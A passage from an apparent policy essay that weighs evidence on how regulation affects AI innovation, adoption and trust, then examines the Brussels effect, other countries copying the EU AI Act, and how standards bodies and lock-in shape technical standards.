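*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) uses a better comparison, based on counts of venture-capital deals in the EU, the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the GDPR, the monthly number of deals closed by EU start-ups fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 percent for companies that depended heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

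Measuring Europe's fall relative to the United States can exaggerate the loss, because an investor who moves one deal from Berlin to Boston lowers the European count and raises the American one. But the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes exaggeration less of a concern. The researchers list uncertainty among the likely causes, since investors could not know what each national regulator would accept. The effect was largest in the first six months, which fits that explanation, but the data end before the second year.

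In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little, in Europe and America, before and after Europe's privacy law. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups.

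The most careful study of a continuing expense concerns French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) studied how companies near that threshold behaved. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, describes their data as covering more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. When export markets grew, most firms responded with more patents, but those just under the threshold responded much less, as if they did not want to grow.

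Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the rules' total effect. The rules worked like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and cut innovation by about 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Only minor patents declined, because a company that was going to cross the regulatory threshold anyway aimed for an innovation big enough to make crossing it worthwhile.

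A small permanent slowdown can delay research more than a single long wait. If a rule slowed the leading country's AI research by 5.7 percent and did not affect its rivals, the leader would lose about three weeks a year. The lost time would exceed the delay from a 30-day review after about 17 months and use up a three-month lead in a little over four years. Nothing suggests that current AI rules slow research by that much, but a government worried about speed should probably examine the yearly paperwork more closely than the review.

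### How far this applies to frontier AI

A typical app developer earns little, so even a modest legal bill can put it out of business. A frontier developer spends billions on computing and can afford lawyers. The French result also depends on companies being willing to stay small. A developer growing as fast as the frontier companies will not keep its revenue just under $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework under California's SB 53. And if rules mostly discourage minor improvements, they are least likely to stop a company trying to build the world's most capable model.

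The studies apply more to start-ups that adapt existing models for hospitals or banks. These start-ups handle sensitive data and need outside money early, and companies with both traits did worst after the GDPR. Such start-ups also do much to spread AI through an economy. If Jeffrey Ding is right that diffusion decides which countries gain most from a technology, heavy rules on the uses of AI could hurt a country more than heavy rules on frontier models.

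### Evidence on the other side

In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive, a claim now called the Porter hypothesis. A company forced to redesign a product or process may find savings or improvements it had overlooked, and these "innovation offsets" can exceed the cost of complying. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the company already has a compliant product to sell there.

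Reviews of the evidence distinguish a weak claim, that rules lead companies to innovate in the ways the rules require, from a strong claim, that the regulated companies end up better off. In 2013, Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly good support for the weak claim and mixed results for the strong one.

Abiri goes too far when he cites a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb (2018) as proof that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. Cohen and Tubb studied competitiveness, and the most common result in the studies they pooled was no statistically significant effect. Another review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that effects on competitiveness were generally small, which still counts against the view that regulation ruins industries.

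The weak version probably holds for AI. A developer that must test for dangerous skills will get better at testing, and may learn things that help it improve its models. The strong version is more doubtful because nobody can yet measure whether a frontier model is safe, whereas a carmaker can measure its emissions and know that it has met the limit. A developer might spend its money on passing the test rather than on making its models safer.

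Some of Abiri's other evidence compares good regulation with bad regulation. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which new firms try out products under supervision, and he reports that it cut the time to market by 40 percent compared with the regulator's standard process. This does not show that a supervised firm moves faster than an unsupervised one. He also cites a survey of investors who wanted clearer rules, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI. He concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and burdened small banks most.

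In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) grants that complying with the GDPR cost America's 500 largest companies about $7.8 billion by May 2018, but she denies that such laws explain why Europe has no company like Google. Her best argument is that Google and Facebook started in 1998 and 2004, when European internet law was fairly permissive and in some respects close to American law, yet no European equivalents appeared. The EU has since aimed most of its digital rules at large American companies, which have kept innovating.

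Bradford blames Europe's fragmented market, as well as the weaknesses in capital markets, bankruptcy law and immigration policy that Abiri draws from her work. A start-up faces 24 official languages and many national rules, so it struggles to grow beyond its own country.

Bradford is persuasive about the past, but her argument does not rule out the newer laws adding to the harm from these older problems. Venture deals fell after 2018, and Europe's bankruptcy laws did not suddenly change that year. Some of the fragmentation also comes from regulation, as Bradford says when she describes France's separate requirements for software updates and the different ways member states apply the same EU law.

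For frontier AI, China is better evidence for her argument than Europe is. Chinese developers have needed official approval before launching public services since 2023, and in 2024 they attracted $9.3 billion in private AI investment, compared with $109 billion in the United States. Yet they are only months behind American developers. European developers need no such approval and are further behind, so something other than the strictness of pre-release rules must explain most of the difference between China and Europe.

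### What the AI Act has cost so far

The Commission estimated in 2021 that a company selling a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on complying with the AI Act and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. Together, these costs come to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A company with no quality-management system would also have to build one for €193,000 to €330,000 and spend about €71,000 a year maintaining it, a much greater burden for a start-up than for a large company like Siemens.

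The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, put the Act's total cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimate objected that the Center had treated ordinary AI spending as if it were all high-risk. Neither side can yet check its forecast, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027.

The 2021 estimates do not cover frontier models, which the Commission's original proposal did not single out. A rough calculation suggests that frontier developers could bear the cost. At ten times the Commission's highest figure, a compliance system would cost €3.3 million, or about 4 percent of a $100 million training run, and the largest runs now cost much more. Kerry calls fears that safety requirements would hinder AI "overblown", partly because many companies have already developed their own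 good practices. He gives no figures, but the argument makes sense for a company that would test its models anyway.

Europeans have also had to wait for some AI products:

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Wait | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | GDPR |
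| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |

None of these delays came from the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. That claim warrants some scepticism, because a company may delay a product for its own reasons and blame a law it would like to see repealed.

The delays also did little to slow frontier development. Google and Meta kept training models while Europeans waited. Rules like these postponed use in the EU by months, which matters for diffusion, but they barely reduced the American lead.

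### Does trust raise adoption?

The Commission responds that the benefits of rules make up for the burdens they impose. Bradford quotes its argument that mistrust would slow AI development, and that citizens who see AI repeatedly endangering people are unlikely to accept it. On this view, rules should attract users by building trust.

In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70 percent said AI needed regulation and only 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate. About four in five said they would trust an AI system more if it had safeguards such as independent checks. But people often predict their own behaviour badly, and 66 percent of respondents already used AI regularly, although only 46 percent were willing to trust it.

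The Commission's argument looks weaker when countries are compared. In the same survey, 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 percent in advanced ones, and regular use was also higher, at 80 percent against 58 percent. India and Nigeria were among the most trusting countries, and neither has a general AI law. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, 89 percent of Indians said they did, compared with 22 percent of people in Greece, where the AI Act applies.

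Countries rank differently by measured use, but that ranking doesn't help the Commission much. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated what share of people in each country had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, using data from its own products adjusted for people who use other devices. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent, followed by Singapore with 61, and neither has a general AI law. France reached 44 percent, the United States 28 and India about 16.

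India ranks at the top of the surveys but lower in Microsoft's figures, which shows how misleading surveys can be. The Melbourne survey recruited people online, and in poorer countries people who answer online surveys are younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. Microsoft's figures are also incomplete, especially for China, where many people use services that Microsoft cannot track.

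Companies in the EU provide a cleaner test, because the same AI Act applies to all of them. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 42 percent of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5 percent of Romanian ones. The Act cannot explain this eightfold difference, and skills, company size and existing software probably matter much more.

High trust in AI may have causes other than strict rules. Using AI may lead people to trust it. People may also live in a fast-growing economy and expect new technology to improve their lives, or they may trust their government in general. Adoption also depends on how useful AI is. Microsoft credited the rise in South Korea's adoption rate from 26 to 31 percent during 2025 partly to models that had become better at Korean and partly to a craze for cartoon-style pictures.

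These comparisons count against the idea that more rules bring more users, but less strongly against the idea that good governance does. Singapore has few binding AI rules, but it has capable regulators and publishes voluntary testing tools for companies, so it may be both well governed and lightly regulated. France's lead over the United States also suggests that the EU's rules have not deterred people from using AI. To show that governance raises adoption, though, researchers would need to track a country before and after it changed its rules and compare it with a similar country that did not change its own.

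Trust may matter more to institutions than to individuals. Someone who wants help with an email risks little by trying a chatbot, but a hospital that relies on a wrong diagnosis from an AI system may face a lawsuit. Hospitals therefore have more reason to wait for clear rules on testing and liability, and national surveys of chatbot users would not measure this.

### Voters and data centres

Americans showed in November 2026 that the public can slow AI without any AI law. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres on the ballot in 10 states. Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reported that late on election night, 33 had passed or were leading, and about a dozen places had yet to announce results. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting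 Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures.

These local measures have probably had a modest direct effect on American computing power so far. Some banned construction, but others were temporary or advisory, and a company can look for another town. The places that voted were also not typical, since somebody there had cared enough to organise a vote. But other towns may not be much more welcoming, as only 11 percent of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community, according to a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll cited by the Times Republican. If a developer loses a site and needs a year to replace it, the delay is about twelve times as long as a 30-day review.

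The campaigns before the votes were mostly about how data centres affect residents, not about weak AI regulation. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, points to electricity costs and local control, and activists also complained about water, noise and lost farmland. A better test for dangerous models would not have addressed any of these concerns. Distrust of AI may have added to the opposition, since 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. However, the pollsters asked about the two together, so the figure does not show how many of these voters feared the technology rather than higher electricity bills.

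## How a large market exports its rules

A government that accepts the drawbacks of regulating AI at home may gain influence abroad. The EU hoped for this when it wrote the AI Act, which *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025) describes as meant to serve as a global benchmark. By the end of 2026, several countries had adopted the Act's way of sorting AI by risk, but fewer had adopted similarly heavy duties and penalties.

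### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that market forces alone can turn one jurisdiction's law into a worldwide rule, without a treaty or a threat. This is the Brussels effect, and it requires five conditions to hold together:

1. **A large market.** Foreign companies would lose more by leaving than by complying. This depends on how much they sell there compared with what they could sell elsewhere.
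2. **Regulatory capacity.** Officials have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting them out.
3. **Strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell in places with looser ones, but not the other way round.
4. **Targets that cannot move.** Investors can take their money abroad when a rule becomes a burden, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
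5. **Products that are costly to split.** Making one version for the strict market and another for everyone else is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive.

The first four conditions only make a company comply inside the strict market. It complies everywhere if the fifth holds too.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, is an example. Dow Chemical announced that everything it produced would meet the law, wherever it was sold, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its products. Running two production lines would have cost them more than selling the European version in the US too.

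This de facto effect can lead to a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. Bradford expects exporters that already comply to lobby their own governments for the same rules, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same costs. However, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, found this route documented for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. More often, a government copies a law because the text is ready and seems good. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that EU laws are detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries with few specialist lawyers. The EU also promotes its rules in international bodies and can make them a condition of trade.

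### How well AI fits the conditions

The EU's market is large but less dominant than it was. When Bradford wrote, the EU had the world's biggest economy, but the United States has since overtaken it. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market. OpenAI or Google would be reluctant to leave the EU market, but they could survive without it.

The EU's regulatory capacity is improving from a low base. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its powers over frontier models in August 2026 and was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November. An earlier issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reported criticism within Europe that enforcement was slow and under-resourced.

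The EU meets the strictness condition partly because Washington has held back from regulating. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the United States, in contrast to the EU, will stick to self-regulation for the major developers. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) also draws this contrast. Without a competing US federal law, the AI Act is the strictest binding law on frontier models that most Western developers face.

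European consumers will not move to avoid the Act, and it covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained. A regulator can order a company to stop selling a chatbot, but it cannot easily keep out an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Bradford's account relies on the power to shut out offenders, and that power is weakest against open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead.

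The fifth condition is the hardest to apply. Siegmann and Anderljung compare a company's profits outside the EU if it sells the EU version there with its profits if it makes a second version. In simplified form, it sells one version everywhere when

D + L > S + V

where D is the cost of maintaining two versions, L is the cost of adapting the second one to other countries' rules, S is the sales lost elsewhere because customers prefer the unrestricted version, and V is the running cost of applying EU rules to customers outside the EU.

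Suppose L and V are zero, and the EU requires a label that would lose a company €1 million in sales outside the EU. Maintaining a separate version without the label costs €100,000 a year, so the company makes two versions. Now suppose the EU bans some training data, and leaving that data out would lose the company €50 million in sales elsewhere. Training a second model costs €200 million, so the company sells the EU version to everyone.

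The formula excludes the one-off cost of meeting the EU's rules, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. An expensive test that a developer runs once per model can therefore spread more easily than a cheap duty that adds a cost for each customer.

The AI Act's rules on how developers build and test frontier models will probably spread further than its rules on how services look. Some benefits of the development and testing rules can't be confined to Europe. A developer can't protect only the European copies of its model from theft, and anyone in the world can read a published summary of training data.

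### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecasts in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The table compares their forecasts of the de facto effect with what has happened since. The start dates for the postponed duties come from Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and the number of signatories of the labelling code comes from CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

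| Part of the Act | Would companies apply it worldwide? (2022 forecast) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | No test until duties begin in August 2028 |
| AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | No test until December 2027 |
| AI for credit, education and policing | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly local | No test until December 2027 |
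| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the final Act covered them | Most large Western developers have signed the code of practice |
| Telling users about chatbots and AI-made content | Likely for some, but probably a weak effect | About 190 organisations have signed a labelling code; the duty began in August 2026 |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Too early to judge |

Their most confident forecast, about AI in regulated products, is still untested because of the postponement. They were right that general-purpose models might come under the Act. The code of practice for those models is the best evidence so far.

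Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 for the whole code, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and frontier developers such as OpenAI. Meta and the large Chinese developers are absent. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They also get a say in how the code works. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined a task force on applying it.

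It is much less clear that the code changed what these companies do outside Europe. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes how OpenAI presented its safety work as matching the code. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety frameworks in 2023, before work on the code began, and its drafters borrowed from such frameworks. California now requires similar frameworks. Better evidence would be a practice that developers adopted because of the code and applied worldwide, and that no other law required. No such case has been well documented yet. The code may still matter by making it harder for companies to drop practices they had adopted voluntarily.

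Labels on AI-made content are just as hard to attribute to EU rules, because China has required them since September 2025 and California passed its own law on them in 2024. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw this difficulty because California already had a bot disclosure law when they wrote.

There is clearer evidence that companies treat Europe differently. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models directly, though they could use other companies' products built on them.

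### What other countries copied

A country can copy the Act's wording, such as its sorting of AI uses by risk, without checking that companies meet their duties or setting penalties large enough to matter to a big company.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, only partly resembles the EU's AI Act. It singles out "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its high-risk rules. The Korean government also promised at least a year without fines. For the most powerful models, it chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order and in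 California's law, rather than the EU's 10²⁵. The Korean duties on high-impact AI also took effect before the EU's high-risk duties, which were not due until August 2026 even under the original timetable.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also classifies systems by risk and requires checks on high-risk ones. It adds support for the domestic AI industry. The law leaves much of the detail to government decrees, so its substance depends on what officials write and enforce.

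Brazil came closest to copying the substance of the AI Act. The bill its Senate passed in December 2024 bans some uses of AI, gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and a human review, and allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 percent of turnover. It also requires developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training, which goes beyond the Act. But the lower house also had to approve the bill, and Brazil's influence as an example depends on the bill becoming law.

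Japan rejected the European approach. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 contains no fines and mainly asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice.

Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish between imitation, where a government copies a law before anyone knows how well it works, and learning, where it copies one that has worked. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil were all imitating, since nobody had yet seen the EU's high-risk duties in operation. Their choices are evidence that the Act was influential, but not that it was good.

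### The "Brussels mirage"

The legal scholar Anna-Julia Saiger argues that the AI Act's influence abroad is largely a "Brussels mirage". Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng of East China Normal University take up the phrase and develop the idea in the Fudan University journal *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026). They argue that the EU cannot spread rules worldwide for a technology in which it is so far behind. By their figures, American companies released about 73 percent of the leading large models in 2025, and 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups went to companies in the EU.

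This weakness gives American companies bargaining power, because they can offer investment, delay their products or threaten to leave. In July 2025 a group of European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral also asked for a two-year pause in key duties, and the Commission proposed a postponement that November. In Yu and Shu's view, most countries now practise "selective adoption", taking individual tools from EU law without the framework.

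Pressure from Washington makes this easier. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. In a joint statement that November, South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change its treatment of American firms. Bertuzzi reported that the administration also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice.

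Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and platform laws more than AI, and it is hard to tell how much they achieved. The EU did postpone its high-risk duties, but its own companies had asked for that, and the technical standards were not ready. According to Uuk, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security. Still, a government willing to use tariffs and chip exports against other countries' digital rules is a harder test of the Brussels effect than Bradford had in mind in 2014, when she thought foreign governments could do little to resist it.

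The EU did not lead the internet industry either, but its data-protection law, the GDPR, spread widely. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans the GDPR's rights to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. A regulator needs a market that foreign companies want to reach, which it can have without any frontier developers of its own.

Yu and Shu are more convincing about expertise. Officials can write a rule about deleting personal data without building a search engine, but writing a good test for a frontier model takes people who understand such models, and most of them work for American or Chinese companies. Europe's lack of developers therefore weakens the Brussels effect mainly by making it harder for the EU to regulate well, which the Commission could partly fix by hiring experts.

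Companies can withhold services by region, but they rarely do so for long. Google's Bard, Meta's assistant and Apple Intelligence all reached the EU within about 18 months of their American launches. This suggests the EU market is still too valuable to abandon, though a delay gives a company time to lobby for softer rules. The EU's postponement of other AI rules left the duties on frontier models in force.

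Yu and Shu conclude that China should avoid copying the EU and build its rules gradually from existing laws and standards. Their evidence supports the narrower advice not to adopt a whole foreign law before it has been tried. It doesn't support their broader claim that rules need a technological lead, because they never explain why the GDPR succeeded without one.

### What the mechanism rewards

The Brussels effect is a problem for the White House's claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. A large market that passes an early, workable law can export binding rules even if it buys most of its AI from abroad. By that logic, the United States could export rules whenever it chose to pass some, and extending its lead over China by a few months would make little difference.

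But this only partly supports the governance-first view. Of the five conditions, only regulatory capacity clearly overlaps with governance quality. Singapore is a capable regulator, but a developer could ignore its market if complying became expensive, so good rules there would have to spread by persuasion. China has a large market and strict rules, yet Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that it could produce a similar de facto effect, because companies often make separate products for China already.

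Being early also has a drawback, because a poor first law can still set the pattern. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, whose work Yu and Shu discuss, warn that a law's flaws spread along with its strengths. Governments without the staff to tell the two apart are most at risk of copying the flaws. An older EU law on liability for defective products spread to more than a dozen countries, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, although it had led to few significant lawsuits in the EU.

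So far, other countries have mostly borrowed the AI Act's vocabulary. South Korea kept the idea of risk levels but changed the penalties and the threshold, and Japan did not adopt the model at all. Governments that legislate from 2028 onwards will see how the high-risk duties worked in practice. If the duties work badly, being first may do the EU more harm than good, since critics in other countries can point to its experience.

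### The same effect inside the United States

Bradford built her theory on an older idea, the California effect. California was too big a market to lose, so companies met its strict consumer and environmental rules and often applied them to everything they made. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that California's AI rules might spread in the same way and eventually influence federal law.

The first half of that has begun to happen. SB 53 is hard to confine to California, since many of the leading developers have their headquarters there and anyone can read a safety framework published for Californians. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and New York copied enforceable duties as well as wording.

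The federal government, by contrast, has tried to override the state laws. Bradford's lobbying route is weaker here. An exporter that complies with a strict foreign law wants the same law at home because some of its domestic competitors escape the cost. SB 53 already covers all the large American developers, so a federal copy would give none of them an advantage over the others. They do have a reason to want one national law instead of several state ones, but they would save more if that law were weaker than California's.

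## How technical standards are set

The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to manage the quality of their work, but it leaves most of the engineering detail to technical standards. Standards also let products from different companies work together, often without any law requiring their use. A country that deploys first has its best chance of shaping standards when they come from common use. Standards committees tend to reward countries that arrive early with experts and an agreed position.

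### Standards that come from use

An early product gains users, other companies build products that work with it, and the users then find it hard to switch. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market in which a technology improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose two incompatible systems, A and B, let AI agents exchange messages. Companies choose between them one at a time. Each company is equally likely to prefer A or B. It gives its favourite 10 points and the other system 7, then adds 1 point to each system for every company already using it.

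At first every company picks the system it prefers, so the gap in users between A and B rises and falls by chance. But once A is four users ahead, it also attracts companies that prefer B. If A has 10 users and B has 6, such a company would get 16 points from B and 17 from A. It chooses A, and so does every company after it.

Each system has a 50 percent chance of winning if they start even, and the contest takes 16 choices on average. If A has two users before B appears, its chance rises to 75 percent, and if it has four, it is certain to win.

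A better system may then fail. Suppose A has 20 users when someone launches system C, which every company values at 15 points. The next company would get at least 27 points from A and only 15 from C, although every company would gain if they all moved to C together. A government can rescue a losing system cheaply only if it acts early. When A is five users ahead of B, a subsidy of just over 2 points persuades a company that prefers B to choose it. When A is 20 users ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 17 points.

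Companies have used this theory deliberately. The Santa Fe Institute's text *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former Sun Microsystems executive, as saying that Sun launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

Lock-in is weaker when people can connect rival systems. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, notes that a railway gains more from a gauge when more of its neighbours use it. Changing gauge means re-laying track, but a programmer can often write software that translates between two protocols. Sceptics also point out that a technology may be popular because it is good. An entry on the legal website FindLaw counts a case as lock-in only if people are stuck with something when a better alternative is known and not too costly to adopt.

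In Arthur's model, a country's advantage in AI comes from a lead in users. A country whose frontier models are three months ahead gains little of that advantage if its customers can easily switch.

### Standards that come from committees

Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write about 80 percent of international product standards, according to the political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*. Their standards go through five main steps:

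1. **Proposal.** A national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, usually suggests a topic, and the members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start work.
2. **Drafting.** Experts write a series of increasingly specific drafts. Most of them work for companies, which pay for their time and travel.
3. **National votes.** Each country's standards body has one vote. A draft generally needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's active members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.
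4. **Publication.** Companies can buy the standard and follow it if they wish.
5. **Reference in law or procurement.** The standard becomes binding if a government writes it into a law, or a large buyer into its contracts.

An international standard can shape regulations even in countries that had no expert involved in writing it, because members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards whenever possible.

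Committees work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition. An objection counts only if it has a technical reason. Committees don't reopen settled questions unless members reject the whole draft, so a country that joins late can usually change only the details.

Europe's new standard on quality management for AI, EN 18286, shows how long setting a standard can take. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure that let the two European standards bodies responsible skip the final vote on a draft if national bodies had already responded well to it. EN 18286 seems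 to have had a final vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one that closed in June 2026.

The bodies published the standard in July, but publication alone has no legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials check a standard against the AI Act and then list it in the EU's official journal. After that, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the Act it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that EN 18286 reached this stage on 14 October 2026, more than three years after the first request.

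Such delays helped bring about *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties. Outsiders also find the standards process hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how open the standards bodies are.

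### What the main bodies have produced

Four bodies matter most for AI. The counts for the first two come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

| Body | What it is | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | 44 standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage AI, and 48 in development |
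| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | The European committee on AI | 18 publications, including EN 18286, and 35 in development, on subjects such as cybersecurity and human oversight |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | The United Nations agency for telecommunications | Standards mainly for AI in networks and media, such as a 2019 framework for machine learning in 5G and later networks |
| NIST | A US government agency that advises on standards but does not represent the country at ISO | The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and an initiative on AI agents |

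Most work on AI standards concerns vocabulary, data quality and how companies organise themselves. None of the major standards that Portail Qualité lists is a test of whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Other countries can't adopt the US government's hacking test as a standard while it stays classified.

### Who gets their way in committees

Büthe and Mattli found that European companies did better than American companies at ISO and IEC. The two groups would have done about equally well if large economies simply imposed their preferences. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and received 1,385 responses. First drafts of international standards differed from American companies' existing practice more often than from European companies' practice.

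They attribute this to how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, which compete with one another and earn money by selling their standards. These organisations treat news about international standards work in Geneva as a benefit for paying members. A European country usually has one national body, organised much like ISO. The national body passes this news on to companies, collects their views and presents a single position.

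| Survey answer | American companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement is important for influencing a standard | 73% | 79% |
| They know about a new standard by the last stage at which they can change it | Under 70% | 83% |
| They often ask their national body for help | 3% | 16% |
| Standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |

When Büthe and Mattli compared companies with similar exports, size and costs of changing their products, European companies were still about 7 percentage points more likely than American ones to take part often in setting standards.

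The pattern reverses in finance. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli report that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards. American institutions for setting financial rules are well coordinated, while European ones are not. The relative power of the two economies is the same in both fields, so it can't explain the reversal.

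The survey is old and relies on companies' self-reports. It included no software developers or Chinese companies. China has since become much more active. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that the country has dramatically increased its participation and leadership in ISO and IEC over the past few decades.

To do well in this system, a country needs a national body that hears about proposals early, persuades domestic companies to agree, and keeps sending competent people to meetings for years. This depends on how well institutions work, so it is a kind of governance quality, distinct from technical leadership. The country does not need the best products, but it does need enough expertise to give technical reasons for its objections. Good organisation does not guarantee good rules, since a well-organised country could promote a weak safety standard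 as effectively as a strong one.

### What happened in mobile telephony

In the 1980s the United States regulator required analogue mobile networks to use one standard, while European countries ran several incompatible ones. The two sides swapped approaches when phones became digital. European telecommunications authorities set up a group in 1982 to design a common system, GSM. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to launch it by 1991, and European law reserved radio frequencies for it. American regulators let each operator choose its own system, and the operators chose several incompatible ones.

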